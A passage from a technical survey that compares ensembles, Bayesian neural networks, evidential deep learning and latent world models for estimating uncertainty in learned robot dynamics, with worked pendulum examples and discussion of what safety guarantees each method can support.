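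More data from the old route would not correct this, for the same reason that Young's data never revealed the hidden bit. Ma and colleagues recommend checking during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold, and waiting or gathering more information when they may not. They give no experiments for this proposal, and it works only for assumptions that the system can check.

| Assumption | Use in the proof | Known relaxation | Status in rich environments |
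|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed noise, known R | limits the effect of noise on the prediction | hard limits, sub-exponential noise, learned state distributions | often plausible, but R is uncertain |
| Full state measured | fixes the kernel matrix and makes errors independent | known limits on sensor errors or their covariance | fails with hidden variables; learned states have no uniform bound |
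| Inputs don't depend on current noise | keeps the gambler's odds from being favourable | already allows adaptive choices, but several tighter bounds don't | holds for ordinary runs with the wider bounds |
| Resets or access to any safe state | lets the learner find a good policy | learned reset probabilities; single-run learning without a safety guarantee | fails after irreversible changes |
| Smoothness | makes the norm finite | mismatch of at most ε | fails at contact unless the model is split there |
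| Fixed dynamics | lets all the data describe one function | discarding old data, with a known limit on drift | fails with wear and with people who adapt |
| Few inputs | keeps β small and σ shrinking | grid-based bounds; staying near known trajectories | fails for raw images and for many robots |
| Realizability | puts the true system in the plausible set | mismatch of at most ε; a list of theories with positive prior | nobody can verify it from data alone |

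## Benchmark experiments: deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

When a robot touches things, its dynamics can jump abruptly on contact, and they often have a dozen or more inputs. Gaussian processes (GPs) with common kernels work poorly in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next state. Probabilistic ensembles have since become the usual dynamics model for robots whose state is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Most of the evidence for them is reward on benchmark tasks, which tests the uncertainty estimates only indirectly.

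### How an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty

Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the next state. Training minimises the sum, over all recorded transitions, of

(y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²,

where y is the next state that actually occurred. The first term penalises errors, but less so where the network predicts a large variance. The second term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. If the errors around some input are typically 0.3 and the network cannot reduce them, the loss is lowest at σ² = 0.09.

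Chua and colleagues train five such networks, each on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the recorded transitions until it is as large as the record. About 63% of the transitions appear in any one sample. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, because the samples are much alike there, but they can disagree where data are scarce.

The law of total variance then splits the variance of the ensemble's prediction:

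total variance = average of the σ² + variance of the μ.

The average of the networks' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three networks predict the pendulum's speed one step ahead, once from a familiar state and once from an unfamiliar one.

| State | Predicted means | Predicted variances | Average variance | Variance of the means |
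|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.19, 1.20, 1.21 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In the unfamiliar state, the total variance is 0.10 (standard deviation 0.32), and more than half of it comes from disagreement. This makes the state a good place to collect informative data, but a cautious controller should avoid it.

The law of total variance is exact for a prediction made by picking one of the networks at random. The variance of the means measures ignorance about the pendulum only if the networks are a fair sample of the plausible dynamics, and even then five is a small sample. If the true function is like a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five networks, then at any given input it lies outside the range of their predictions one time in three. For the same reason, a planner that plans for the highest of the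 five predicted costs underestimates the true cost of a fixed policy one time in six. If the predictions are also normally distributed, an interval of two standard deviations of the means around their average contains the truth only 82% of the time.

To predict many steps ahead, Chua and colleagues simulate 20 copies of the system, called particles. In one version of their method, each particle keeps the same network for the whole run, and in the other it switches to a random network at every step. Keeping the network better represents uncertainty about something constant, such as an unknown friction coefficient. Suppose each network is wrong by a constant amount per step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across networks, and the errors add up. After 100 steps, the particles' standard deviation is 10 if they keep their networks, but 1 if they switch, because the errors partly cancel. Keeping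 the networks also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole run, because the variance among particles with the same network is aleatoric and the variance between the networks' averages is epistemic.

### The entropy version

Variance is a poor summary when the outcome is a category, such as whether the pendulum falls. The information-theoretic version uses entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits:

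mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty. If three networks predict a fall with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.35 bits. If all three networks predict 0.5, the entropy of the averaged prediction is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero.

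The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction has no closed-form formula when the networks predict normal distributions. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) therefore compares the networks in pairs, using a measure that can be computed exactly. For two networks that predict the same variance σ² and means that differ by Δ, the measure equals Δ²/(8σ²). Means that differ by 0.3 score 0.28 if the predicted noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 28 if it has a standard deviation of 0.02. Dividing by the variance makes sense for predicting average rewards, since noise would blur a small error anyway. It suits a hard constraint on the state less well, because an error of 0.3 does the same damage at both noise levels.

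### Why the two parts mix

The split is only an estimate, and the part labelled irreducible can change as data arrive. Suppose a push tips the pendulum over with a fixed but unknown probability, and that before any trials every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and the entropy averaged over those values is 0.72 bits, so the formula classes most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. If the pendulum then falls in each of a thousand trials, both parts drop almost to zero, although the pendulum itself has not changed. The 0.72 bits were a reasonable initial guess at how random the push was, but a controller that treated them as fact would conclude that it could learn little by trying the push.

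The variance version has a similar fault. A network that fits both a mean and a variance to two measurements at the same input will, on average, estimate half the true noise variance. With ten measurements, it will estimate 90% on average. The aleatoric estimate therefore tends to grow with more data and is too small where data are scarce.

When a model is too simple, some of its epistemic uncertainty appears as aleatoric uncertainty. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 points of a noise-free curve, x + sin 4x + sin 13x. The largest network fitted the curve, and ensemble disagreement was small near the data and large beyond them, as it should be. The two smaller networks could not fit the curve everywhere, and neither ensemble disagreement nor three other methods for measuring uncertainty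 about the weights detected their errors. The learned variance did track the errors, although it was meant to measure noise and the data had none.

A wrong noise estimate also distorts any measure of epistemic uncertainty that divides by it. If a network overestimates the standard deviation of the noise tenfold, a given disagreement counts for a hundred times less in the pairwise measure above. At least near the data, a safety argument is better based on the total uncertainty than on what remains after subtracting the estimated noise, which may include the model's own error. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance output takes arbitrary values far from the data, so the total is unreliable there too.

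### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights w and updates it with Bayes' rule,

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w),

so that weights that explain the data well gain probability. The prediction is an average over this posterior distribution, and its spread is the epistemic uncertainty. GP regression does the same with functions and has an exact formula for the result. For a large network nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so researchers approximate it in one of three main ways.

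Sampling methods sample weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Chua and colleagues note that these methods can be accurate given enough computation, but that is a heavy requirement for a model that has to be retrained after every trial.

Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, often an independent normal distribution for each weight. Assuming independence can make the result far too confident. For example, if the data determine the difference between two weights well but not their sum, and the posterior correlation between the weights is 0.99, the standard fit understates the spread of the sum by a factor of ten. At a new state where the prediction depends on the sum, the interval is then a tenth of the right width.

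Dropout switches off random units during training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep dropout on at prediction time and use the spread of predictions over many passes as a measure of uncertainty. This takes little extra compute, but the spread depends on the dropout rate. For a model with a single weight and a dropout rate of 10%, the standard deviation is a third of the prediction, whether the model was trained on ten measurements or a million.

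Results with dropout depend heavily on the rest of the algorithm. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined dropout with the particle method from PETS, the ensemble algorithm of Chua and colleagues. On a simulated walking task, the new method earned 278% more reward than PETS and 20% more than MBPO, a later ensemble method. Deep PILCO, an earlier learner based on dropout, failed on every task except a simple pendulum.

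Better approximation of the posterior would not solve the problem of choosing a prior. An engineer may know that a pendulum's friction lies between 0.1 and 1, or that its acceleration changes by at most 9.8 per radian, but neither fact is a statement about the network's weights. The usual prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution around zero, and what this implies about the dynamics, including how steeply they can change, depends on the architecture. For example, in a ReLU network with one input and a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, the slope of the network's function far from the origin has a standard deviation of 4 with one hidden layer of 32 units, 16 with two such layers, and 32 with one hidden layer of 2,048 units.

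An engineer could rescale the weights until the slopes look sensible, but would then have to check every other property that matters, such as how sharply the function can bend. With suitable scaling, an infinitely wide network becomes a GP, whose kernel is easier to interpret than a prior over weights. Even an exact posterior would support only the kind of guarantee that Lederer and colleagues prove for GPs, which applies to dynamics drawn from the prior, not to one particular machine.

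### What the benchmarks measured

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, two tasks with a seven-joint arm, and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. On every task, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a popular algorithm that uses no dynamics model. On the running task, it needed 1/125 as much data as PPO. A GP did slightly better than PETS at balancing the pole but was too slow to run on the other three tasks.

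They also removed the parts of the model one at a time. Ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best overall, and a single network that predicts only a mean did worst. Of the two variants in between, a single network with a variance output tended to beat an ensemble without one. The standard tasks have no random disturbances, so the variance output was probably capturing the network's own errors, as in the experiment of Abbas and colleagues.

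In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of ensemble to simulate many short runs from states the robot had actually visited, and trained a model-free learner on the results. On a four-legged walking task, their algorithm, MBPO, performed as well after 300,000 steps as the model-free learner alone did after 3 million. Runs of a single simulated step gave much of the benefit. On a hopping task, runs of 200 steps were accurate enough to learn from but produced a worse policy, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate.

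Their paper also contains a theorem, which bounds how much worse a policy can do in reality than in the model. The gap is at most

2γr(εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ),

where r is the largest reward per step, γ the discount factor, εₘ the model's average error on the data of the previous policy, and ε_π the distance between the new policy and the previous one. Errors and distances are probabilities between 0 and 1. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is about 598. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that a related bound for short runs, taken literally, favours not using the model at all. They get a more useful bound by measuring how fast the model's error actually grew as the policy changed, which makes it an extrapolation from experiments.

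In practice, the policies did not exploit the model much. On the hopping task, the model's predicted rewards were highly correlated with the real ones, and on all the tasks the model tended to underestimate real rewards. Long searches through world models have instead produced overestimates, and Janner and colleagues suggest that the short runs explain the difference.

Malik and colleagues tested whether better probabilities would improve such learners. They used an ensemble of the kind Chua and colleagues introduced and added a small correction to each predicted distribution, fitted on held-out transitions after every trial. The corrected learner did at least as well as the uncorrected one on all three MuJoCo tasks. They also tested the correction with a dropout network on a stock-keeping problem, using real sales data from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. It cut the units wasted or out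 of stock from 20,506 to 16,793. The corrected model ordered more, so it wasted more food but ran out much less often.

They also prove that, for systems with finitely many states, a policy's value under the true dynamics equals its value under any calibrated model. This result holds only if the model is calibrated over the states and actions that the policy itself visits. The model of the wet floor would fail this condition because it was calibrated on the old route but not at the new entrance.

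### Does disagreement track the error?

A few studies have looked at the uncertainty itself. Frauenknecht et al. (2024) trained an ensemble on a spiral of data from a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, then mapped the model's true error and the networks' disagreement across the two-dimensional state space. The error was low near the data and grew with distance from them, and disagreement was low in the same regions as the error.

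Their algorithm, MACURA, stops each simulated run as soon as the disagreement passes a threshold. MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most MuJoCo tasks and often performed better in the end than the model-free learner. A theorem in the paper bounds the gap between real and simulated rewards by the largest model error inside the trusted region. Nobody can compute that error, so the algorithm defines the region by disagreement instead. Frauenknecht and colleagues justify this by assuming that each network has enough capacity to represent the dynamics accurately.

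The threshold does not correspond to a fixed error in radians or metres. MACURA sets it to a multiple of the 95th percentile of the disagreement after one simulated step, and the multiple needs tuning for each task. On a simulated humanoid, the policy exploited the model when the multiple was too high, and the learner overfit when it was too low. Replacing the pairwise measure with another published measure of disagreement made learning diverge. Disagreement therefore tracked error well enough to improve learning, but only with the right measure and a tuned threshold.

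*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses another problem, that switching networks at random turns their disagreement into extra noise. This makes a simulated random walk spread out much faster than the real one. The paper's method, Infoprop, estimates the real noise by combining the networks, giving more weight to those that predict less variance. For the three networks in the unfamiliar state above, it would draw the next speed from a distribution with mean 1.15 and standard deviation 0.20, instead of 0.32. It then uses the disagreement to estimate how much information about the real system each simulated step loses. A simulated run ends when the loss from one step or the total loss becomes too large.

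On the hopping task, Infoprop's runs of up to 100 steps closely matched the distribution of real data in the one state variable that the paper plots, while MBPO's 11-step runs were already widely spread. Learning was unstable on the humanoid task, and Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting by the model-free learner.

Infoprop's assumptions matter more for safety than the run length. It assumes that inside the trusted region the networks do not underestimate the noise and that their errors average out to zero. A safety proof would have to show that the errors average out, because an error shared by all the networks does not. In the example, if the true next speed is usually 1.5, Infoprop's narrower distribution is further from the truth than the wide one. The termination rule is meant to prevent this, but it only reacts to disagreement between the networks.

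These tests all used low-dimensional states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that such an ensemble became more uncertain as a simulated run went wrong, whereas a model trained on images could become less uncertain.

### How all the networks can be wrong together

The networks in an ensemble share their architecture, their training method and most of their data, so they can share their errors. Suppose the pendulum's air resistance is 0.1ω², the learner has data for speeds ω from 0 to 2, and its model can represent only straight lines. Every member of the ensemble converges to about 0.2ω − 0.067, which predicts a negative resistance at rest. After 10,000 noise-free measurements, the members' predictions at rest differ by about 0.0007, while their error is 0.067. After a million, the error is over 900 times the disagreement, and this ratio keeps growing with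 more data, so no fixed scaling factor β can turn the disagreement into a bound.

Abbas and colleagues studied the effect of such errors on learning in Acrobot, a simulation of a gymnast swinging on a bar. Planning with a large enough model sped up learning, but planning with a model that was too small could ruin it. Weighting the simulated data by the model's uncertainty allowed the agent to learn efficiently even from an imperfect model. They suggest combining disagreement with the learned variance, since each can reveal errors the other misses.

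Larger networks remove this cause of shared error but not the others. Suppose the pendulum has a mechanical stop at 25 degrees and the training data contain only free swings up to 20 degrees. Nothing in the data would lead any network to predict a bounce, so they may agree closely on a swing that passes through the stop. A hidden load that never changed during training would mislead all of them in the same way.

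### Why there is no equivalent of the norm bound

Networks could in principle have a guarantee if the true dynamics were among the networks of a given architecture that fit the data to within the noise. The error of any one of these networks at an input would then be at most the largest disagreement between any two of them at that input. But finding this largest disagreement is a hard search problem, and an ensemble contains only the few networks that ordinary training reached. The ensemble's disagreement is therefore only a lower bound on the one the guarantee needs. Estimates of a Lipschitz constant or an RKHS norm from data have the same limitation.

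A GP gives the worst-case error without a search because the kernel provides a formula for it. Without noise, σ(x) is exactly the largest value at x of any function that has norm 1 and is zero at all the measured inputs. Multiplying σ(x) by the norm bound B gives the worst case over every function the assumptions allow. A neural network has no such formula for its weights. A large network with unlimited weights can fit the data and still take almost any value elsewhere. Limiting the weights would help, but someone would have to justify the limit for the real machine, as with B.

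Safety theorems assume calibration. Wendl and colleagues, for example, assume a uniform bound and suggest recalibrating on held-out data to achieve calibration in practice, but recalibration corrects only average coverage.

### The case for ensembles

Supporters of ensembles can answer that a GP without a justified B is a heuristic too, and that it scales worse. The assumption of sufficient capacity is also easier to meet than it may sound. Abbas and colleagues made their networks small on purpose, and they note that networks of reasonable size can represent Acrobot well.

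*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-wheeled robot that used an ensemble and Infoprop to learn to race from 11 minutes of real driving. The robot clearly beat a controller based on a conventional model. Engineers often train such robots in hand-built simulators, which take a lot of work and can be inaccurate when contact matters. Dyna-SAuR, a related method that keeps the robot away from both failures and uncertain regions of the model, had about a hundred times fewer failures during learning than methods that only keep the expected cost within a budget. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that Dyna-SAuR has no rigorous guarantee.

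These results are good evidence that disagreement between the networks is useful for robots with low-dimensional states and enough data near the task, but much weaker evidence about the size of the error in any particular state. Another method, UPSi, rigorously calculates which states the robot can reach according to the ensemble's predictions. The real robot stays within those states only if its dynamics match the ensemble's predictions wherever the networks agree with one another.

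## Experiments and proofs on evidential deep learning

Ensembles multiply the computation needed for planning. A planner that tries 500 action sequences of five steps each needs 2,500 predictions per decision from one network and 12,500 from an ensemble of five. Evidential deep learning aims to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with one network in a single pass. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible probabilities or means, called a second-order distribution, instead of a single probability or mean. A wider distribution represents higher epistemic uncertainty.

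### Evidence for classes

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, have the network output a number eₖ ≥ 0, called evidence, for each of K classes. Evidence works like a count of examples that support the class. It defines a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over sets of K probabilities that add up to 1, with parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1. If S is the sum of these parameters, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S and the uncertainty is K/S. For example, if there are ten classes and the network outputs evidence of 40 for the first and 0 for the others, then S is 50, the first class has a probability of 0.82, and the uncertainty is 0.2.

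Suppose an evidential classifier predicts whether the pendulum will fall or stay up. With no evidence for either class, the predicted probability of a fall is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 49 for each, the probability is still 50% but the uncertainty is 0.02. An ordinary classifier would output 50% in both cases.

The training loss is the expected squared error of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, plus a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. In one test, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified the rotated digit as a 2 or a 5 with high confidence, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply once the rotation passed about 50 degrees.

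### Evidence for numbers

A dynamics model predicts numbers, and Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, adapted the idea to them. They assume that each measurement y comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and the network outputs four parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over that mean and variance. The parameters are m, ν, a and b (γ, ν, α and β in the paper), and they give

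prediction = m, aleatoric variance = b/(a − 1), epistemic variance = b/(ν(a − 1)).

Suppose the network outputs m = 1.2, ν = 4, a = 3 and b = 0.08 for the pendulum's next speed. The aleatoric variance is then 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) and the epistemic variance is 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). The parameter ν acts as a count of imaginary measurements, because the average of four measurements with variance 0.04 also has variance 0.01. With ν = 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the epistemic variance would be 0.08.

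Training minimises the sum over all examples of

−ln p(y) + λ|y − m|(2ν + a).

Here p, the distribution of y after averaging over the unknown mean and variance, is a Student t-distribution with centre m, squared scale b(1 + ν)/(νa) and 2a degrees of freedom. The second term penalises evidence in proportion to the prediction error, and λ is now the weight of this penalty. Amini and colleagues report overconfidence with λ = 0 and inflated uncertainty when λ is too high.

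On nine standard regression datasets, the method was about as accurate as an ensemble of five networks. Its predicted distributions fitted the test data as well as or better than the ensemble's, and a prediction took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with more than 3 for the ensemble. Amini and colleagues also trained a network on 27,000 indoor images to estimate the distance to the object at each pixel. Its average calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On outdoor driving scenes, which were not in its training data, its uncertainty rose about as clearly as it did for the other methods.

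### Why the loss does not determine the uncertainty

The first objection is that the network has to output a distribution over probabilities (a second-order distribution), but the training data contain only outcomes. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) considers a learner that minimises the expected loss of a probability θ drawn from its second-order distribution. For squared error and the other usual losses, the average of θ has a lower expected loss than random draws of θ, so the best second-order distribution is always a single point, however few data there are.

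Suppose an engineer gives the pendulum the same push twice, and it falls once. If the learner's distribution for the probability of a fall is uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 1/3. If the distribution is a single point at 0.5, the error is 1/4. Minimising the loss therefore leads, after only two trials, to complete certainty that the push tips the pendulum exactly half the time.

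Averaging over θ before computing the loss, as Amini and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. In the classification version, the loss becomes −ln(αₖ/S) for the class that occurred. Multiplying every α by 100 leaves this loss unchanged, so it doesn't favour high evidence over low.

The usual remedy is to penalize departures from the uniform distribution. But the loss is an average over examples, so the best distribution is the same for three falls in ten trials as for 300,000 in a million. With the logarithmic loss and a penalty of weight λ on each example, it is the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after 1/λ trials with the same proportion of falls. The learner's uncertainty therefore depends on λ but not on the amount of data. For λ = 0.1, its estimate is 0.33 ± 0.13 after either ten trials or a million.

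Bengs and colleagues suggest reducing λ as data accumulate, but point out that someone outside the learner would then be setting its uncertainty. For repeated pushes from one state, λ = 1/N would give the Bayesian answer after N trials. In a dynamics model, each state would need its own λ, based on the number of relevant measurements nearby, and that number is what the epistemic uncertainty was supposed to express.

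They also simulated a fair coin and one that lands heads 5% of the time. With λ = 0.00001, no uncertainty remained after ten tosses. With λ between 0.1 and 10, the uncertainty shrank as tosses accumulated. This seems to contradict the argument above, but the published figures match a single penalty for the whole dataset, not the penalty per example in the paper's formula. After 100,000 tosses, the distribution was about ten times as wide with λ = 10 as with λ = 0.1. It was equally wide for both coins, although the observed frequency of heads is 2.3 times as uncertain for the fair one.

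For ordinary probabilities, some losses encourage forecasters to report what they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of a fall is 30% minimises the expected squared error by forecasting 30%. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no such loss exists for second-order distributions.

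One forecaster may consider every probability of a fall from 0 to 1 equally likely, while another knows that the probability is exactly 0.5. Both expect a fall half the time, so both expect the same average loss from any given answer. The same answers are therefore best for both, and no loss on single outcomes can make each forecaster's honest answer the only best one for that forecaster.

The theorems in the 2023 paper are stronger, stating that under certain conditions the honest answer cannot even tie for best. This seems too strong with two classes, because the squared error of the averaged prediction meets the first condition, yet under that loss the honest answer ties with every other answer that has the same average. But a tie gives no reason to get the width of the distribution right, so the practical conclusion still holds. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning about epistemic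 uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, such as the one a kernel gives a Gaussian process.

### One parameter too many

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) identifies a further problem with the regression version. The network outputs four parameters, but a t-distribution has only three (centre, scale and degrees of freedom), so different values of ν and b can fit the data equally well. The table shows three versions of the pendulum prediction, all with m = 1.2 and a = 3.

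| ν | b | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty for an error of 0.2, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.0005 | 0.0495 | 0.6 |

All three give the same t-distribution, with a total variance of 0.05, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Only the penalty term does, and it favours the smallest ν whatever the data are. At the true minimum of the loss, nearly all the uncertainty would count as epistemic, even after a million measurements.

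Bengs and colleagues (2023) object to the same penalty because it grows without limit as ν increases. A network that had learned the noise distribution perfectly would therefore have an infinite loss if it output full certainty.

In practice, the method often gives sensible results, and Meinert and colleagues investigated why. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 points of the curve x³ between −4 and 4, with noise of standard deviation 3. The epistemic uncertainty was high outside that range, as in the original paper, but the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3. Early in training, large errors push ν down quickly, and this effect weakens as the fit improves. The final value of ν therefore depends mainly on how slowly the network learned each region. Meinert and colleagues call the method a heuristic and conclude that only relative changes in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful.

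"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression" proposes using the scale of the t-distribution, which the data determine, as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. This corrects the aleatoric estimate, but ν still depends on how training proceeds. The paper also warns that when the noise varies between regions, some of it ends up in the epistemic estimate. For a pendulum in gusty conditions, some states could then seem unexplored even after thousands of measurements, and a cautious controller would avoid them unnecessarily.

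### Comparison with retraining

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for judging the second-order distribution. If a new network were trained on each of many fresh datasets of the same size, the spread of the networks' predictions would show how much those predictions depend on the particular data. A faithful method should output roughly that spread. For a push that tips the pendulum 30% of the time, estimates of that probability would vary by about ±0.14 with ten trials and ±0.0005 with a million. The penalised loss with λ = 0.1 gives ±0.13 in both cases, which is about right for ten trials and far too wide for a million.

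Jürgens and colleagues found, by theory and experiment, that evidential methods for classification, regression and counts do not meet this standard. They also list 16 methods that measure epistemic uncertainty in different ways, using evidence counts, variance, entropy or mutual information. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) also concludes that, for a broad family of these methods, epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data.

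The spread under retraining does not bound the error either, because the retrained networks can all be wrong in similar ways, as ensemble members can.

### What survives the objections

Many uses, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which measurement to take next, only require the uncertainty to rank inputs correctly. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that evidential methods are popular for such tasks and that many papers claim the best results. The *Mirage* paper argues that the methods mostly provide this kind of ranking, and that adding uncertainty about the network itself improves them. Doing so gives up some of their original advantage, since it usually takes several networks or several passes.

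Even the ranking is not guaranteed far from the data, where the loss provides no information. In a ReLU network, ν extrapolates much as a predicted variance does, so the evidence can grow with distance from the data. The tests on x³ used one input and extended only a few units beyond the training range, so we can infer little from them about a robot arm with 14 inputs.

Other researchers have tried to fix the training. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) finds that the gradients of the loss vanish where uncertainty is high, so the network stops learning from the examples it fits worst, and proposes a new penalty to correct this. The penalty may improve accuracy, but the argument with the two forecasters still applies to any penalty on single outcomes.

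Some methods instead train the network on out-of-distribution examples and require it to output low evidence for them. For the pendulum, an engineer could add random states at high speeds. This works for gaps in the data that the engineer anticipates, but Amini and colleagues note that choosing suitable examples is hard in most applications.

The model's excess loss is a better-defined target for epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) splits the expected loss of a prediction into an irreducible part and an excess part due to imperfect knowledge. For squared error, these are the noise variance and the squared error of the predicted mean. Bengs and colleagues describe a method by Jain and others (2021) that trains a second model to predict the excess loss and uses its prediction as the epistemic uncertainty.

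Excess loss can be checked against outcomes, unlike the width of a second-order distribution. Suppose the pendulum model's mean squared error on new data is 0.13. If the squared difference between two measurements from the same state and action averages 0.08, the noise variance is half of that, 0.04. The remaining 0.09 is the model's own squared error, so the model is typically wrong by 0.3. Repeating a measurement exactly is easy in a simulator but hard on a robot. The second model also has to extrapolate wherever there are no data, and it predicts the typical error, but a safety proof needs the largest error.

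### Evidential uncertainty in a planner

*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds evidential outputs to the dynamics model of TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a latent world model and plans with it. The resulting method, MUARL, samples many action sequences, simulates them in the model, and combines them with more weight on the better ones. It penalises sequences whose predicted safety cost or model uncertainty exceeds its limit. The weights of the two penalties are Lagrange multipliers that adapt during learning, typically rising while a limit is exceeded and falling when it is not.

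In a navigation task with a simulated car, evidential uncertainty detected unfamiliar situations much better than an ensemble. It also did better than normalizing flows, networks that estimate how likely an input is under the training data. According to the paper, this made exploration near forbidden regions safer. On the navigation tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks, MUARL stayed within its safety limits more often and had lower total safety costs than the model-free and model-based methods it was compared with. Its task performance was competitive, and it needed only modest extra computation.

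These results support using evidential uncertainty as a ranking. If all its values were twice as high as they should be, doubling the limit would correct for it, so the limit, like MACURA's threshold, does not correspond to a fixed error. SOOPER also adds an uncertainty penalty to its forecasts, but a theorem gives the size of its penalty, provided the uncertainty satisfies a uniform bound, whereas no theorem does so for evidential uncertainty.

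In contrast, *Learning from World Feedback* found that penalizing the dynamics model's uncertainty in a collision-avoidance planner raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Four world models whose mean squared errors differed by up to a factor of two produced statistically equivalent planning results. The paper recommends using signals from the environment instead, such as the smallest distance measured by a laser scanner and the estimated time to collision.

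One possible explanation is that penalizing uncertainty differs from the robustness step of a safety proof. Berkenkamp et al. and Koller et al. use uncertainty to widen the set of possible next states, and they rule out an action only if the widened set includes an unsafe state. For the same uncertainty, a simple penalty is as large in an empty car park as beside a wall. It can therefore steer a planner away from open but unfamiliar ground and onto a familiar route close to obstacles, and more accurate uncertainty estimates would not prevent this.

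## Experiments on latent and video world models

MUARL, the evidential planner, makes its predictions inside a latent world model, as do many other methods for robots that act from camera images. An encoder turns each image, together with a memory of earlier images and actions, into a latent state z, a list of a few hundred numbers or more. A latent transition then predicts the next z from the current z and an action. Small additional networks use z to estimate the expected reward or whether the robot has failed. An imagined rollout starts from one encoded real image and applies the transition repeatedly, using each prediction as the input for the next. Errors in these predictions go uncorrected because the model receives no further images.

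The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model, which the Dreamer family of algorithms uses. One training objective is for the latent state z to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and the reward. The other is for the transition to predict the state that the encoder produces once the next image arrives. Neither objective forces z to keep a detail that matters only for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

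### Estimating uncertainty without copying the model

Training five separate copies is practical for a network that predicts joint angles. Video models typically have billions of parameters, and Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, consider ensembles of them generally intractable. Ensembles of latent models have another problem, because each copy would learn its own latent coordinates. The 50th number in one model's z does not correspond to the 50th number in another's, so subtracting their predictions is meaningless.

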